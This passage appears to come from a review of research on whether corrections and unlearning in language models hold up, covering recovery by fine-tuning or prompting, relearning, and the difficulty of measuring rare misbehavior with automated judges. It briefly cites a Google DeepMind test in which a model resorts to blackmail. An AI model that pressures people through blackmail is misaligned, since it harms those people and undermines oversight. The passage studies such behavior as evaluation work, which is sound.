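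When a company serves a model unchanged, users can vary only what they put into it. For ordinary use, Deeb and Roger suggest that testers count how often direct questions bring out the information. Fine-tuning still gives a cautious estimate of what untried prompts might recover, as it did for nearly all the models Che and colleagues tested. But a behavior that returns only after fine-tuning on thousands of examples isn't an immediate danger to users of the unchanged model.

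Yoon and colleagues accept that not answering is often enough if the goal is only to control outputs. It isn't enough if the developer has promised to delete someone's data, because that promise concerns the model's training and applies however the company releases the model. A model is also likely to change before long, since developers compress models to save memory and train new versions from old ones. Either step can bring back suppressed behavior. Even if removal is perfect, a search tool can give the model the missing information during ordinary use.

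### Predicting behavior in deployment

Some tests predict the results of others. Song and colleagues' audit predicted how readily a model would relearn overall, but not which facts would return. Fine-tuning gave a useful warning of what prompting could recover. A study by He and colleagues showed that one correction weakened under unrelated training while another held, which is direct evidence about those models and that training.

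None of these studies tracked corrected models in everyday use to see whether those with worse recovery scores misbehaved more often. The test scenarios may also differ from anything users do. Google DeepMind calls its own blackmail test highly contrived, so the rate of blackmail in that test can't be used as an estimate of the rate when customers use the model.

Measuring the behavior in real use is possible but difficult. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind ran automatic judges over answers to 50,000 random, anonymized user prompts, and warned that many of the cases the judges flagged were probably false positives. The likelihood calculation shows why. Suppose a behavior occurs once in 10,000 answers, and a judge catches every case but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers. Among 50,000 answers, it would flag about 5 real cases and 50 false ones, so only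 about 9% of the flags would be correct.

People could check the flagged answers by hand, but the real cases would still be few. If one corrected model misbehaved once in 10,000 answers and another twice, 50,000 answers from each would include about 5 cases from the first and 10 from the second. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so testing whether recovery scores predict such differences would take far larger samples or a more common behavior.
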